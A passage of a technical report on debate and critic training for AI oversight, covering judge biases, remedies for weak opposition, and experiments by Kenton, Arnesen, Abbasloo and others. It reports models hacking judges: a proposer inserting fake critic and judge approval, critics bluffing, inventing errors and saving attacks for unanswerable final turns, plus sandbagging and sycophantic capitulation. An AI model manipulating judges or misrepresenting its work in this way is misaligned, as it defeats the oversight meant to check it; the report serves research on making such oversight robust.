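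Averaged over eight models, the first model adopted the counterargument 56.1 per cent of the time when it came in a later turn and 43.6 per cent when the two arguments appeared side by side. It adopted wrong counterarguments about 45 per cent of the time in the later turn and 31 per cent side by side. For right ones, the rates were 66 and 56 per cent. Presenting the counterargument later therefore increased bad changes of mind more than good ones. The gap between the adoption rates for right and wrong counterarguments, which is the net benefit of hearing them, was 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 points in the later turn. GPT-4o mini was an exception, adopting counterarguments more often when it saw them side by side.

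In this experiment, the counterargument both came later and came from a user, to whom chat models tend to defer. The model was also reconsidering its own answer, while the judge in a rebuttal check assesses someone else's. The results therefore don't measure the size of the order effect in a rebuttal check, but they do suggest some precautions. A developer can put the whole exchange in a single prompt and give both speakers neutral labels, so that the critic never appears to be the user. For an opposite-argument check, the judge should receive both cases in the same format and under the same label.

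Human judges also remember earlier exchanges. When Jones and colleagues told participants after each discussion whether their answer was right, participants followed 67 per cent of the advice from an advisor with a record of being right and 21 per cent of the advice from one with a record of being wrong. People will therefore judge an advocate they recognise from earlier questions partly on its reputation. A fresh copy of a model judge does not remember earlier exchanges.

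### Measuring effort with paired prompts

Anthropic's test of political bias is one way to measure how evenly a model argues. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing points of view. A pair might ask for persuasive essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how similar the two responses were in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether each response acknowledged the other side.

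The even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Refusal rates varied less, from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4, so counting refusals would have missed most of Llama 4's imbalance.

Anthropic tested its own models with its own grader, Claude. It gave its models a system prompt that asks for balance, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. To check the grader, Anthropic compared Claude's grades with GPT-5's, and the two agreed on 92 per cent of individual pairs. Human graders agreed with each other on 85 per cent.

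The remaining disagreements involve failures that a developer would want to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked, or in which one side's case was notably more persuasive, with deeper arguments and better evidence. A grader that misses these failures would let a policy put little effort into the opposite case as long as the text looked cooperative.

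Two equally thorough essays are a reasonable target on a political topic with no agreed answer, but factual questions need a different test. If one answer is true, a sincere advocate for the false one will usually have less evidence to offer, so unequal depth doesn't prove unequal effort.

A developer can get round this by keeping the side fixed and changing the policy's incentive. The policy argues for B twice, first as the opposite of its own answer and then as its own answer, and a fresh copy of the judge reads each case. Suppose the judge's credence in B is 0.30 after the first case and 0.65 after the second. The truth of B has not changed, so the difference of 0.35 must come from how the policy argued. The test would have to run throughout training, and a policy that could tell when it was being tested might argue well only during tests.

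### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to reward the critic, or the writer of the case for B, for winning, so that it gains nothing from weak opposition. This addresses the incentive but not the starting imbalance, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes shows. If the policy hedges in every sampled case for B, there is no unhedged case to reinforce. In a 2026 study, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that when a debater deliberately under-performed, training corrected it more slowly.

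The reward also fails when the judge gives B no votes out of eight for every version of its case, because all the versions earn the same and the policy learns nothing about arguing for B. This is harmless if B is false, but if the judge is wrong, B's advocate gets no training on the questions that need it. A credence read from the judge's probabilities, as in the debate training by Arnesen and colleagues, would still show which version came closest to winning a vote.

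Developers can easily enforce equal budgets by giving both sides the same number of words and the same amount of hidden reasoning, so that the policy cannot reason at length about A and only briefly about B. But a policy can fill its budget with caveats, and persuasiveness does not depend only on length. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, models gave way 84.5 per cent of the time when the user simply asserted that the answer should be the other option, compared with 56.1 per cent when the user gave full reasoning. The bare assertion also had a lower net benefit, at 17.1 points.

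A developer can also have the policy write several cases for B and keep the one that moves the judge most. This protects against an occasional weak attempt but biases the estimate in B's favor. If the judge's true credence in B is 0.5 after every case and the developer estimates it from eight votes, the best of eight cases will score about 0.75 on average through luck alone. This lowers the margin for A whether or not A is true. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen case removes this error. The developer should also give the case for A the same number of attempts.

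More attempts also help little if they repeat the same arguments. In 195 New York Times debates, *Argument Collapse* found that 65.3 per cent of the main arguments in human essays were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent in model essays. The models came from different developers, so using an outside model to argue for B may not supply the missing argument either.

Earlier versions of the policy, known as checkpoints, can set a lower limit on effort. The developer has a checkpoint from before training write a case for B too, and uses whichever case moves the judge more. If the old checkpoint regularly does better than the current policy, the policy has become worse at arguing for B or has stopped trying. This comparison cannot reveal a weakness that was there from the start, or a failure to improve at arguing for B, since the policy would still match its checkpoint. Using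 old checkpoints as the only opponents would be a mistake, given how little the unchanging critics achieved in the DeepMind runs.

Swapping the order of the two sides is the usual remedy for a judge who favours one position on the page. Khan and colleagues showed their judge each debate in two versions, with the answers and arguments in opposite order. Averaging the two verdicts cancels a constant preference for one position, but it cannot recover information lost to that preference. If a judge always sides with whoever appears last, the average is 0.5 on every question and the reward no longer depends on the answer.

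Developers can swap the order of two speeches only if neither responds to the other. In a sequential debate, the second speech answers the first, so reversing them makes the exchange incoherent. Carro and colleagues could only run a new debate with the other model going first, which mixes the effect of order with any change in what the models say. Developers cannot reverse the order in the rebuttal check, because the critic needs something to rebut.

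If both sides write their final turns simultaneously, without seeing each other's closing speech, neither gets the last word. But neither can answer the other's final claims, so both are free to bluff. Debaters that are evenly matched in one format may also be mismatched in another. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 6 rating points in sequential debates, but GPT-4o led by 53 points in simultaneous debates, which corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of the time.

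Finally, a developer can correct for the difference in strength between the two roles. The policy would get one Elo rating for defending its chosen answer and another for arguing the opposite case, much as Carro and colleagues rated each model twice, and the reward would subtract the stronger role's expected advantage. But a policy mostly chooses answers it has reason to think are right, so some of its lead when defending them comes from being right, and the correction would subtract that too. The developer can instead compare the two ratings on questions with known answers that the policy got wrong. The truth favours the opposite case on those questions, so any lead the policy still has when defending its chosen answer must come from better advocacy or from the judge's biases.

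## Training runs in which a critic argues against the answer

To find out what a policy learns when the judge's verdict sets its reward, researchers have to train the policy against the judge and compare the verdicts with known answers during training. Experiments on finished debates cannot show this. Few teams have run this test, and they disagree about how accurate the judge remains.

### Debaters trained on assigned sides

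Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant gain. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about short stories that only the debaters could read. On each turn, the side being trained wrote two speeches, and training made the one with the higher reward more likely.

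The model was tested at several stages of training on 433 questions. Its expected win rate in debates against an average version of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent. Over the same period, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate at deciding debates between two copies of the model. A consultant trained in the same way also became more convincing, winning the judge over in 36 per cent of cases at first and about half by the end, but the judge's accuracy with the consultant showed no clear trend.

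After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted about 70 per cent fewer, although this drop was barely statistically significant, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been used in the training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant seems to have learned what persuaded the original judge in particular.

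Most of debate's advantage over a single consultancy came from giving the judge a case for each side, and refutation explains little of it. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time after a single consultancy, 72 per cent with two consultancies averaged, 75 per cent when it read both consultants' speeches together, and 77 per cent after a debate. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, in which neither side could reply, as after debates with two.

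This experiment could not show whether debate improves a policy's answers, because the researchers assigned the answers. To get better answers, a developer needs to let the policy choose its own answer and lower its reward when a critic shows that the answer is wrong.

### A critic against a policy that chooses

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues built the DeepMind experiment discussed in earlier sections, in which one policy argues both for an answer and, as the critic, against it, before a weaker judge that stays fixed. They trained on half of their problems and tested on the other half. They compared the results with those of the same policy trained without a critic and of a policy rewarded for matching the reference answer. The policy trained on reference answers gives a rough upper limit on performance, since a developer who had those answers would not need a judge.

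They tracked how often the proposer was right, and separately how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. For the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Plain accuracy would not reveal judge hacking. For example, if 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 74 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones gives 75 correct verdicts. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones also gives 75 correct verdicts, but its coefficient is 0.38, compared with 0.08 for the first judge.

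Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily as the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, but it stayed stable for much longer when a critic was present. The proposer's accuracy also peaked higher with a critic and stayed near its peak, whereas it declined without one.

| What set the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
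|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Reference answer | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training with the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the unopposed policy and the ceiling. That figure is fragile, because the gap is less than five points and the ceiling comes from a single run. The share would have been 37 per cent if the ceiling had been one point higher, and 57 per cent if it had been one point lower.

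The researchers also estimated a 0.9987 probability that debate had the higher peak, which they concede is overconfident. They sampled several solutions to each problem and counted them as independent evidence, although all attempts at a hard problem tend to fail.

The researchers think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak than that the peak was higher. The table reports each run's best stretch, which they could identify only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and when a policy trained without a critic continues past its peak, its reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls. The table therefore understates the practical advantage of a critic.

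Training two roles at once was unstable, so the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the model as proposer. The policy therefore took longer to reach its peak. Slower learning could also delay judge hacking, so some of the judge's stability may come from the lower rate.

To see when learning stopped, the researchers matched proposers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier or later points. A steady win rate between current versions would not show that learning had stopped, since both could be improving together. The proposer kept gaining on a fixed critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and the critic kept gaining on a fixed proposer until about 25 per cent. After that neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the two cycling through strategies to counter each other.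 Accuracy levelled off at about the same time and then held, so the policy had at least finished most of its learning without the collapse seen in the unopposed runs.

### What the proposer and the critic learned

In one problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the different orders in which the remaining letters might be typed after lunch. Partway through training, the unopposed policy answered 128. It reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ possibilities, and that letter 9 is then typed first.

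This overlooks that letter 9 may already have been typed before lunch, or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. Counting those cases gives 704. The policy's visible solution also included remarks attributed to the critic and the judge, both agreeing with every step, and called the problem an "easy win". The judge itself repeated the argument, found it sound and accepted the answer.

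When a critic took part, the proposer no longer behaved like this late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic's more successful objections pointed to steps the proposer had skipped or not justified. Its quibbles over the wording of problems won a few votes but seldom a majority.

In a problem about the smallest value of an expression, for example, the proposer correctly found a lower bound for one quantity but then assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences that it could not, because the underlying equation would then have only one real solution instead of three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer.

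The critic could also bluff. When a proposer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, the critic accused it of contradicting itself on a special case. The judge solved the problem again, found nothing wrong and accepted the answer. In both examples the judge reached the right verdict by doing the mathematics, and the critic's statement mainly helped by suggesting where to look.

### Word limits and their price

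These results depend on limiting the length of the critic's visible text. In preliminary runs without a limit, that text kept growing, the judge tended to favour length, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They then limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words but set no limit on the critic's hidden reasoning. All three limits kept training stable and led to similar peaks, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the exchange.

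Even under a word limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and wrote that the judge had to reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Adding a critic to counter judge hacking by the proposer therefore introduces a second model that can learn to hack the judge, and the word limit is meant to contain this.

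The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution and can attack whatever looks weakest, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. The researchers think some of this advantage is useful because it forces the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution, but they are less comfortable with how the critic uses it.

A word limit also stops honest critics from explaining themselves. A weak judge may need several steps of explanation to see a subtle error, and a critic that can't fit them into 100 words may do better with a vague accusation. This drawback is probably hard to see on competition problems, because their solutions fill about a page and one sentence can often locate the mistake. The same team wants AI judges for attempts that run to millions of tokens, where a critic would have much more to explain. Developers would probably have to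 find a new limit for each kind of task, and would need some known answers to check it.

### When the judge is weaker

The researchers weakened their judge to test whether a judge that cannot solve the problems itself would rely more on the exchange. The weakened judge's verdicts lasted longest when the proposer could answer the critique, less long when the critic had the last word, and least long with no critic. Accuracy followed the same order. With a reply from the proposer, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without a reply.

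It reached that result with worse verdicts. The weakened judge started from a lower coefficient than the standard judge, but with the reply added, its coefficient fell at a similar speed. The researchers suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more for accuracy than the level, although a lower level slows training.

Giving the proposer a reply did little to improve how either side behaved. In one exchange it worked as intended. The critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative in a correct solution, the proposer restated the calculation and explained why it was standard, and the judge accepted the answer in a few lines. But over the whole run, proposers used their replies for capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. The judge's attention to mathematical detail still improved, as did the proposer's first answers. The researchers see this as tentative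 evidence for extra turns, though they say the turns themselves were not what they had hoped for.

### Better answers with worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which critics exploited the judge more as training went on, even though the proposer's accuracy rose. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems. The proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. In a longer version, each then spoke once more in the same order. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the original Qwen model.

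With the small judge, proposers trained against a critic ended up between those trained without one and those rewarded for correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With the larger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge could recognise nearly all the right answers from the start.

The small judge's accuracy in the longer version fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, and most of its new errors were rejections of correct solutions. The larger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less. The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. In the longer version, some critics first told the judge that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final speech, to which the proposer could not reply.

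The arithmetic from the start of the report explains how answers can improve even when the judge is so often wrong. Suppose the policy is right 70 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 84 per cent of the time, and the average reward is 0.72. After more training, suppose the policy is right 80 per cent of the time, but a stronger critic has cut the judge's acceptance rates to 30 per cent for right answers and 5 per cent for wrong ones. Only 43 per cent of the verdicts are now correct, and the average reward is 0.25.

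A correct answer still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one on average, down from 0.60. That is enough to keep pushing the policy towards correct answers, although more slowly. A developer who could see only the reward, which falls by two thirds, might conclude that the policy was getting worse. In the unopposed DeepMind runs, the reward rose while the answers got worse, so the developer might make the opposite mistake.

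The proposer stops improving if the critic becomes so persuasive that it defeats right and wrong answers equally often, since both then earn the same reward. The DeepMind runs without a word limit may have come close to this point, since the critic won on nearly every problem and accuracy collapsed. The two teams therefore agree on more than their main results suggest, since both found that a critic rewarded only for defeating the proposer learns to manipulate the judge. They differ on whether the proposer can keep improving after that, which probably depends on how much the judge's verdicts still differ between right and wrong answers.

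A better policy is not evidence that the check is reliable. If a judge accepts 98 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones, and 70 per cent of all answers are right, an accepted answer has a 72 per cent chance of being right, only 2 points higher than before the verdict. With the ferocious critic above, an accepted answer is right 96 per cent of the time, but most right answers are rejected. Nobody can tell these two situations apart without known answers. A developer could reasonably use a policy from either kind of run if its answers were good, without treating the judge's acceptance as proof that an answer is right.

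Kenton and colleagues saw the same split when they told the players to misbehave. They instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. Its accuracy began far lower than usual, then recovered to about the same peak with or without a critic. They think the proposer found it easier to win by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. Without a critic, the recovery took about a fifth of training.

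Next, the researchers told the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict every time. This critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed often, and training did not stop this. The judge did worse as a result, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it had with an ordinary critic. The researchers call this a mild test because the critic was prompted to behave badly and had no settled tendency to do so. A policy that had learned deceptive habits in earlier training might not drop them so easily.

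### Removing the critic's reasons to mislead

The other team attributed its critics' behaviour to the rules of the game. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected the solution and lost nothing by making a false accusation. It also spoke last, so its final claims went unanswered. The researchers proposed penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They had tested neither change, and they did not know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether subtler tricks would replace the ones they removed.

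The published curves come from only one run of each method. The researchers also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for the unopposed baseline, and they did not test each ingredient separately. The harsh critics appeared with both judges, so this result is more convincing than the ranking of the methods.

To apply the proposed penalty, someone must decide whether an objection is baseless. If the judge decides, a persuasive critic may also convince it not to apply the penalty. Simultaneous final statements avoid that problem but, as the previous section noted, let both sides bluff.

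A more direct approach would reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth. This requires known answers, so it could not be used where they are missing, but it can show whether a critic can learn the task at all. Kenton and colleagues tried it with solutions from a fixed model, so only the critic changed. They rewarded one version of the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another version when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique. This critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

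The policy could therefore identify many errors that it struggled to convince the judge of. The researchers do not know why. The judge's votes may be too noisy for the critic to learn from, or the judge may stick too firmly to its initial verdict. If the second explanation is right, better incentives for critics would help less than a judge that revises its verdict when given good reasons. The experiment also helps explain the critics in the main runs, which only ever had to argue that the solution was wrong. It is easier to learn where a judge can be misled than how to correct it.

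### When neither side learns

Prover–estimator debate, described in the section on theory, gives the critic a different job. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller claims, the critic gives each one a probability, and the proposer earns reward by finding the critic's errors. The method's guarantees hold when both players have found their best strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training would bring small language models anywhere near those strategies.

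The experiments used Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each game began with a claim that a particular option was correct. Once the proposer had broken this down to a claim simple enough to check, larger models such as GPT-5 mini decided whether it was true by majority vote over several attempts. The critic trained after every batch of games to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. The proposer trained after every fifth batch, with a reward for exposing the critic's errors and for reaching correct answers.

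Training had little effect. The critic's probabilities were slightly better than without training but kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The proposer's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Its outputs hardly differed from those of the original model, so the researchers think an untrained proposer would have performed about as well. In a sample game, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic gave each a probability near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

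Each of the theory's assumptions failed. The critic wasn't well calibrated, the smaller claims did not stay connected to the larger ones, the final checks were noisy, and neither player came close to a best reply to the other. These failures made one another worse. Incoherent claims are harder to check, the critic learns little from noisy checks, and the proposer has no pattern to exploit when the critic guesses at random.

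Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour the truth at equilibrium need not produce a game that models can learn. This is a fair warning, since the theorems do not rule it out. They also argue that the problem lies in the structure of the method and not in the scale of the experiment, but their results cannot establish this. Their models were small, their games were shallow, and a proposer that barely changes cannot show where the incentives would eventually lead. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol was designed to solve. Because the proposer barely changed, the experiment provides little support for their statement that the players learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses, which would have increased the proposer's reward.

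They recommend adding one piece at a time. A developer would first make sure the final checks give consistent answers, then collect coherent breakdowns of claims, then train the critic alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two sides compete. The DeepMind game needed none of this preparation because its policy could already solve many of the problems and its critic only had to write a short objection in ordinary prose.

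### What mathematics can and cannot show

Because the answers were known, these researchers could see when judge hacking began, compare remedies and find the point at which a critic starts to win too often. Critics began to bluster even in mathematics, where the judge can check their claims. That is a reason to expect worse results on tasks where checking is harder.

Kenton and colleagues give several reasons why success in mathematics may not carry over easily to other subjects. A judge that doubts an argument about algebra can do the algebra itself, but it has no similar way to check whether a research proposal is promising, so a polished argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Their judge and policy were also versions of the same kind of model and had probably learned from similar material. The gap between a person and a system far more capable than any person may cause failures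 that do not appear between two related models.

Kenton and colleagues also use a narrow measure of success, which counts a solution as right if its final answer matches the reference, even if the reasoning contains errors that cancel out. They say they want debate mainly because they worry that a policy rewarded for exploiting its supervisor's mistakes, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code, may become generally willing to cheat. Debate might prevent this by correcting those mistakes. The mathematics runs had fewer mistakes in the reward, but the researchers did not measure whether the policy behaved better elsewhere.

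One discouraging finding from these runs may apply to other tasks. When the reward came from reference answers, the policy earned much more on the problems it trained on than on unseen ones. The difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a great deal with reference answers but only slightly with the judge.

The researchers infer that a policy's skill at persuading a judge carries over to new questions better than its skill at mathematics does. They attribute this to a judge's tendency to make the same mistakes on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A policy could therefore learn habits from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them everywhere. In open-ended work, a judge probably has more such weaknesses, so this might happen sooner, and developers might have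 no reference answers to help them notice it.

For tasks of that kind, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. If the small judge's approval rises while the powerful judge's does not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the small one. This can catch tricks that work on only one model, such as those of the consultants trained by Arnesen and colleagues, which transferred poorly to GPT-4o. The method would miss weaknesses that both judges share, and larger models can have the same bias toward confident or lengthy answers as smaller ones. People would still need to examine a sample of the outputs on which the two judges agree.

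## Training runs that reward the answer given after a challenge

The DeepMind runs rewarded the proposer's original answer, and the longer version only let the proposer defend it. Two other teams let the policy change its answer after reading an objection and reward its final answer. This trains a different skill, keeping an answer when the objection is wrong and giving it up when the objection is right.

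Models often give way when challenged, whether or not the challenger is right. Abbasloo and Cheng put 327 questions to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and confronted each answer with objections from 17 challengers, ranging from small open models to leading commercial ones. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53 per cent of the time and Gemma 25 per cent. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 84 per cent of the time and Gemma 93 per cent.

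Newer models vary widely in how often they abandon a correct solution when challenged. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) uses engineering problems in which a student insists that a correct solution is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution on 1.6 per cent of the problems it had solved itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.5 per cent.

### One exchange and its reward

In Abbasloo and Cheng's design, described earlier, a single policy answers a question, writes an objection that proposes an answer, judges whether the proposed answer is correct, and then answers the question again. The policy does not see the correct answer when it writes the objection. A program with the answer key then adds up the reward.

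A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1 and a right ruling earns 0.4. The policy loses 0.5 for capitulation (giving up a right answer) or stubbornness (ending on a wrong answer when the objection offered the right one). A right final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong, because the policy then has to find the solution itself. If the program cannot read the first answer or the ruling, the reward is −0.75 regardless of the other terms.

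Suppose the first answer is right and the objection is wrong. Keeping the answer earns a reward of 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, and accepting the objection earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If instead the first answer is wrong and the objection is right, accepting the objection earns 1.4 and refusing it earns −0.5. Either mistake lowers the reward by 1.9. The two penalties are equal on purpose, because penalising the policy only for giving in to wrong objections would make it steadier but less willing to revise its answers.

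### Which payments reduced capitulation

The researchers compared this reward with several others on Qwen3-8B, using three training runs per reward. The table gives capitulations as a share of all questions scored.

| What the reward paid for | Gave up a right answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the untrained model) | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| A single answer, with no objection | 13.9% | 61.7% |
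| The first answer only, with an objection present | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| The answer after a self-review, with no objection | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| Both answers, with an unpaid ruling on the objection | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Both answers and the ruling | 1.0% | 73.5% |

The policy capitulated less often only when training included objections and rewarded the answers it gave after them. Training it to answer better did not make it better at handling objections.

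Rewarding the ruling reduced capitulation further, but it improved judgement less than that reduction suggests. When the researchers gave both versions the same objections, the version rewarded for its ruling kept right answers 6.2 percentage points more often but accepted right objections 7.6 points less often, and the average of the two rates did not change detectably. Its final answers were probably better because, on these questions, right answers facing wrong objections were more than twice as common as wrong answers facing right objections.

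A further comparison, with only one run per reward, gave more mixed results. Rewarding the first answer alone led to 60.6 per cent of final answers being right, compared with 72.2 per cent for the full reward. Rewarding both answers, with no ruling and no penalties, gave 68.2 per cent. Adding the penalties, the doubled credit and the format rule, still without a ruling, lowered this to 59.9 per cent. Single runs are weak evidence, but rewarding the final answer evidently does not guarantee a gain.

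Specific objections also worked better than vague ones. Accuracy after a challenge rose by an average of 5.9 points over nine benchmarks when the policy wrote its own objections, but by 2.7 points when the researchers replaced them with a fixed, vague complaint about rigour. Objections from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, gave a rise of 5.1 points.

### Copying the challenger and other shortcuts

A policy rewarded for its final answer could stop weighing objections and copy the challenger's answer. The final answer matched the challenger's 69 per cent of the time in the version that rewarded only the first answer and about 71 per cent in the version without a ruling, but 39 to 42 per cent in the versions that rewarded the ruling. In those versions, the policy matched the challenger about as often as the challenger was right, which was only about 40 per cent of the time during training.

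A second shortcut is to give a bad first answer on purpose so that there is something to correct. Abbasloo and Cheng had seen this happen with their own code. Their reward gives no advantage for doing this, because a policy earns 2.4 if it is right throughout and at most 2.4 if its first answer is wrong. First-answer accuracy did not fall in the runs that used an objection.

A policy that never changed its answer would pass both of these checks, so the researchers measured stubbornness separately. Against the 17 challengers, training raised the rate at which Qwen kept right answers from 53 to 89 per cent, but lowered the rate at which it accepted right objections from 84 to 53 per cent. On identical objections, raising the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2 increased acceptance of right objections by 6.5 points and lowered the rate of keeping right answers by 5.3 points. The reward weights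 therefore set the balance between the two errors without making the policy better at telling right objections from wrong ones.

A policy that ignores every objection is a useful baseline. The untrained Qwen model did worse than this baseline, since 68.2 per cent of its first answers were right but only 63.5 per cent of its answers after objections were. The trained Qwen policy reached 75.8 per cent after objections, about 3 points above its own first answers, and the trained Gemma policy gained 9 points over its first answers. The researchers also told the untrained models to keep their first answers, in three increasingly strict wordings. The trained policies still had a better average of the two rates, by 3.5 to 5.2 points for Qwen and 14.4 to 19.0 points for Gemma, so training had taught them more than to reject objections, though not much more in Qwen's case.

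### A reward in four parts

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on science questions. After the first answer, the policy receives a stock comment that gives no information about the solution, and then answers again. The comment may be hostile, neutral or approving, so that the policy can't learn that criticism always means it should change its answer. The reward depends on both answers:

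*R* = 1.0 × *C* + 0.6 × *H* − 1.0 × *G* − 0.1 × *E*

*C* is correction (wrong, then right), *H* is robustness (right both times), *G* is capitulation (right, then wrong) and *E* is persistent error (wrong both times). In any exchange, one of these equals 1 and the others equal 0.

In one example, the model had to find how many peaks a certain acid shows in a carbon-13 NMR spectrum, a measurement that distinguishes carbon atoms by their surroundings. The reference answer is 5. The model first answered 3, then recounted after a comment prompting it to verify its reasoning and answered 5, for a reward of 1.0. Answering 5 both times would earn 0.6, changing from 5 to 3 would earn −1.0, and answering 3 both times would earn −0.1. A reward based only on the final answer would not distinguish the first two cases from each other, or the last two.

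The weights also determine how confident the policy should be in its first answer to keep it. On a question with two options, let *p* be the probability that the first answer is right. Keeping it earns 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) on average, and switching earns (1 − *p*) − *p*, so keeping is better whenever *p* is above about 0.41. A reward for the final answer alone would put the threshold at 0.5. The formula therefore favours keeping some answers that are slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

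The larger model's average accuracy after the comment rose from 45.4 to 55.6 per cent across three science benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer left it at 45.0 per cent. Some of the improvement came from a separate model that Xu and colleagues added to read the candidate answers and pick one. Without that model, accuracy reached 53.0 per cent, and capitulation fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent of questions. With it, capitulation rose to 4.6 per cent, though corrections rose by more.

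Raising the weight on persistent error from 0 to 0.1 produced more corrections. But at 0.4, corrections dropped sharply and capitulation rose, because the policy was now heavily penalized for not changing its answer.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Both rewards depend on the correct answer in every exchange, and both teams leave open whether their methods extend to tasks where no correct answer is available. A developer without the correct answer can still see whether the policy changed its answer, but rewarding either a change or a refusal to change would sometimes reward a wrong answer. In the table, a sound objection is one that identifies a real flaw in what the policy wrote.

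| | Unsound objection | Sound objection |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer | The policy should keep its answer. Paying for a change rewards capitulation. | The policy should keep its answer and repair its argument. Paying for a change rewards capitulation. |
| Wrong first answer | The policy should change its answer, though the objection gives it no reason to. Paying for no change rewards an error. | The policy should change its answer. Paying for no change rewards stubbornness. |

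A policy rewarded for keeping its answer does best by never changing it, and one rewarded for changing its answer does best by always changing it. Neither policy needs to read the objection.

Some models are trained to keep their answers unchanged. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) teaches a model to answer as it would if the user had not named a preferred answer, using the model's own answers as targets. The preferred answers in the training set were always wrong, so the set contained no suggestions the model should have followed. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested cases where a model had answered wrongly and the user offered the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections.

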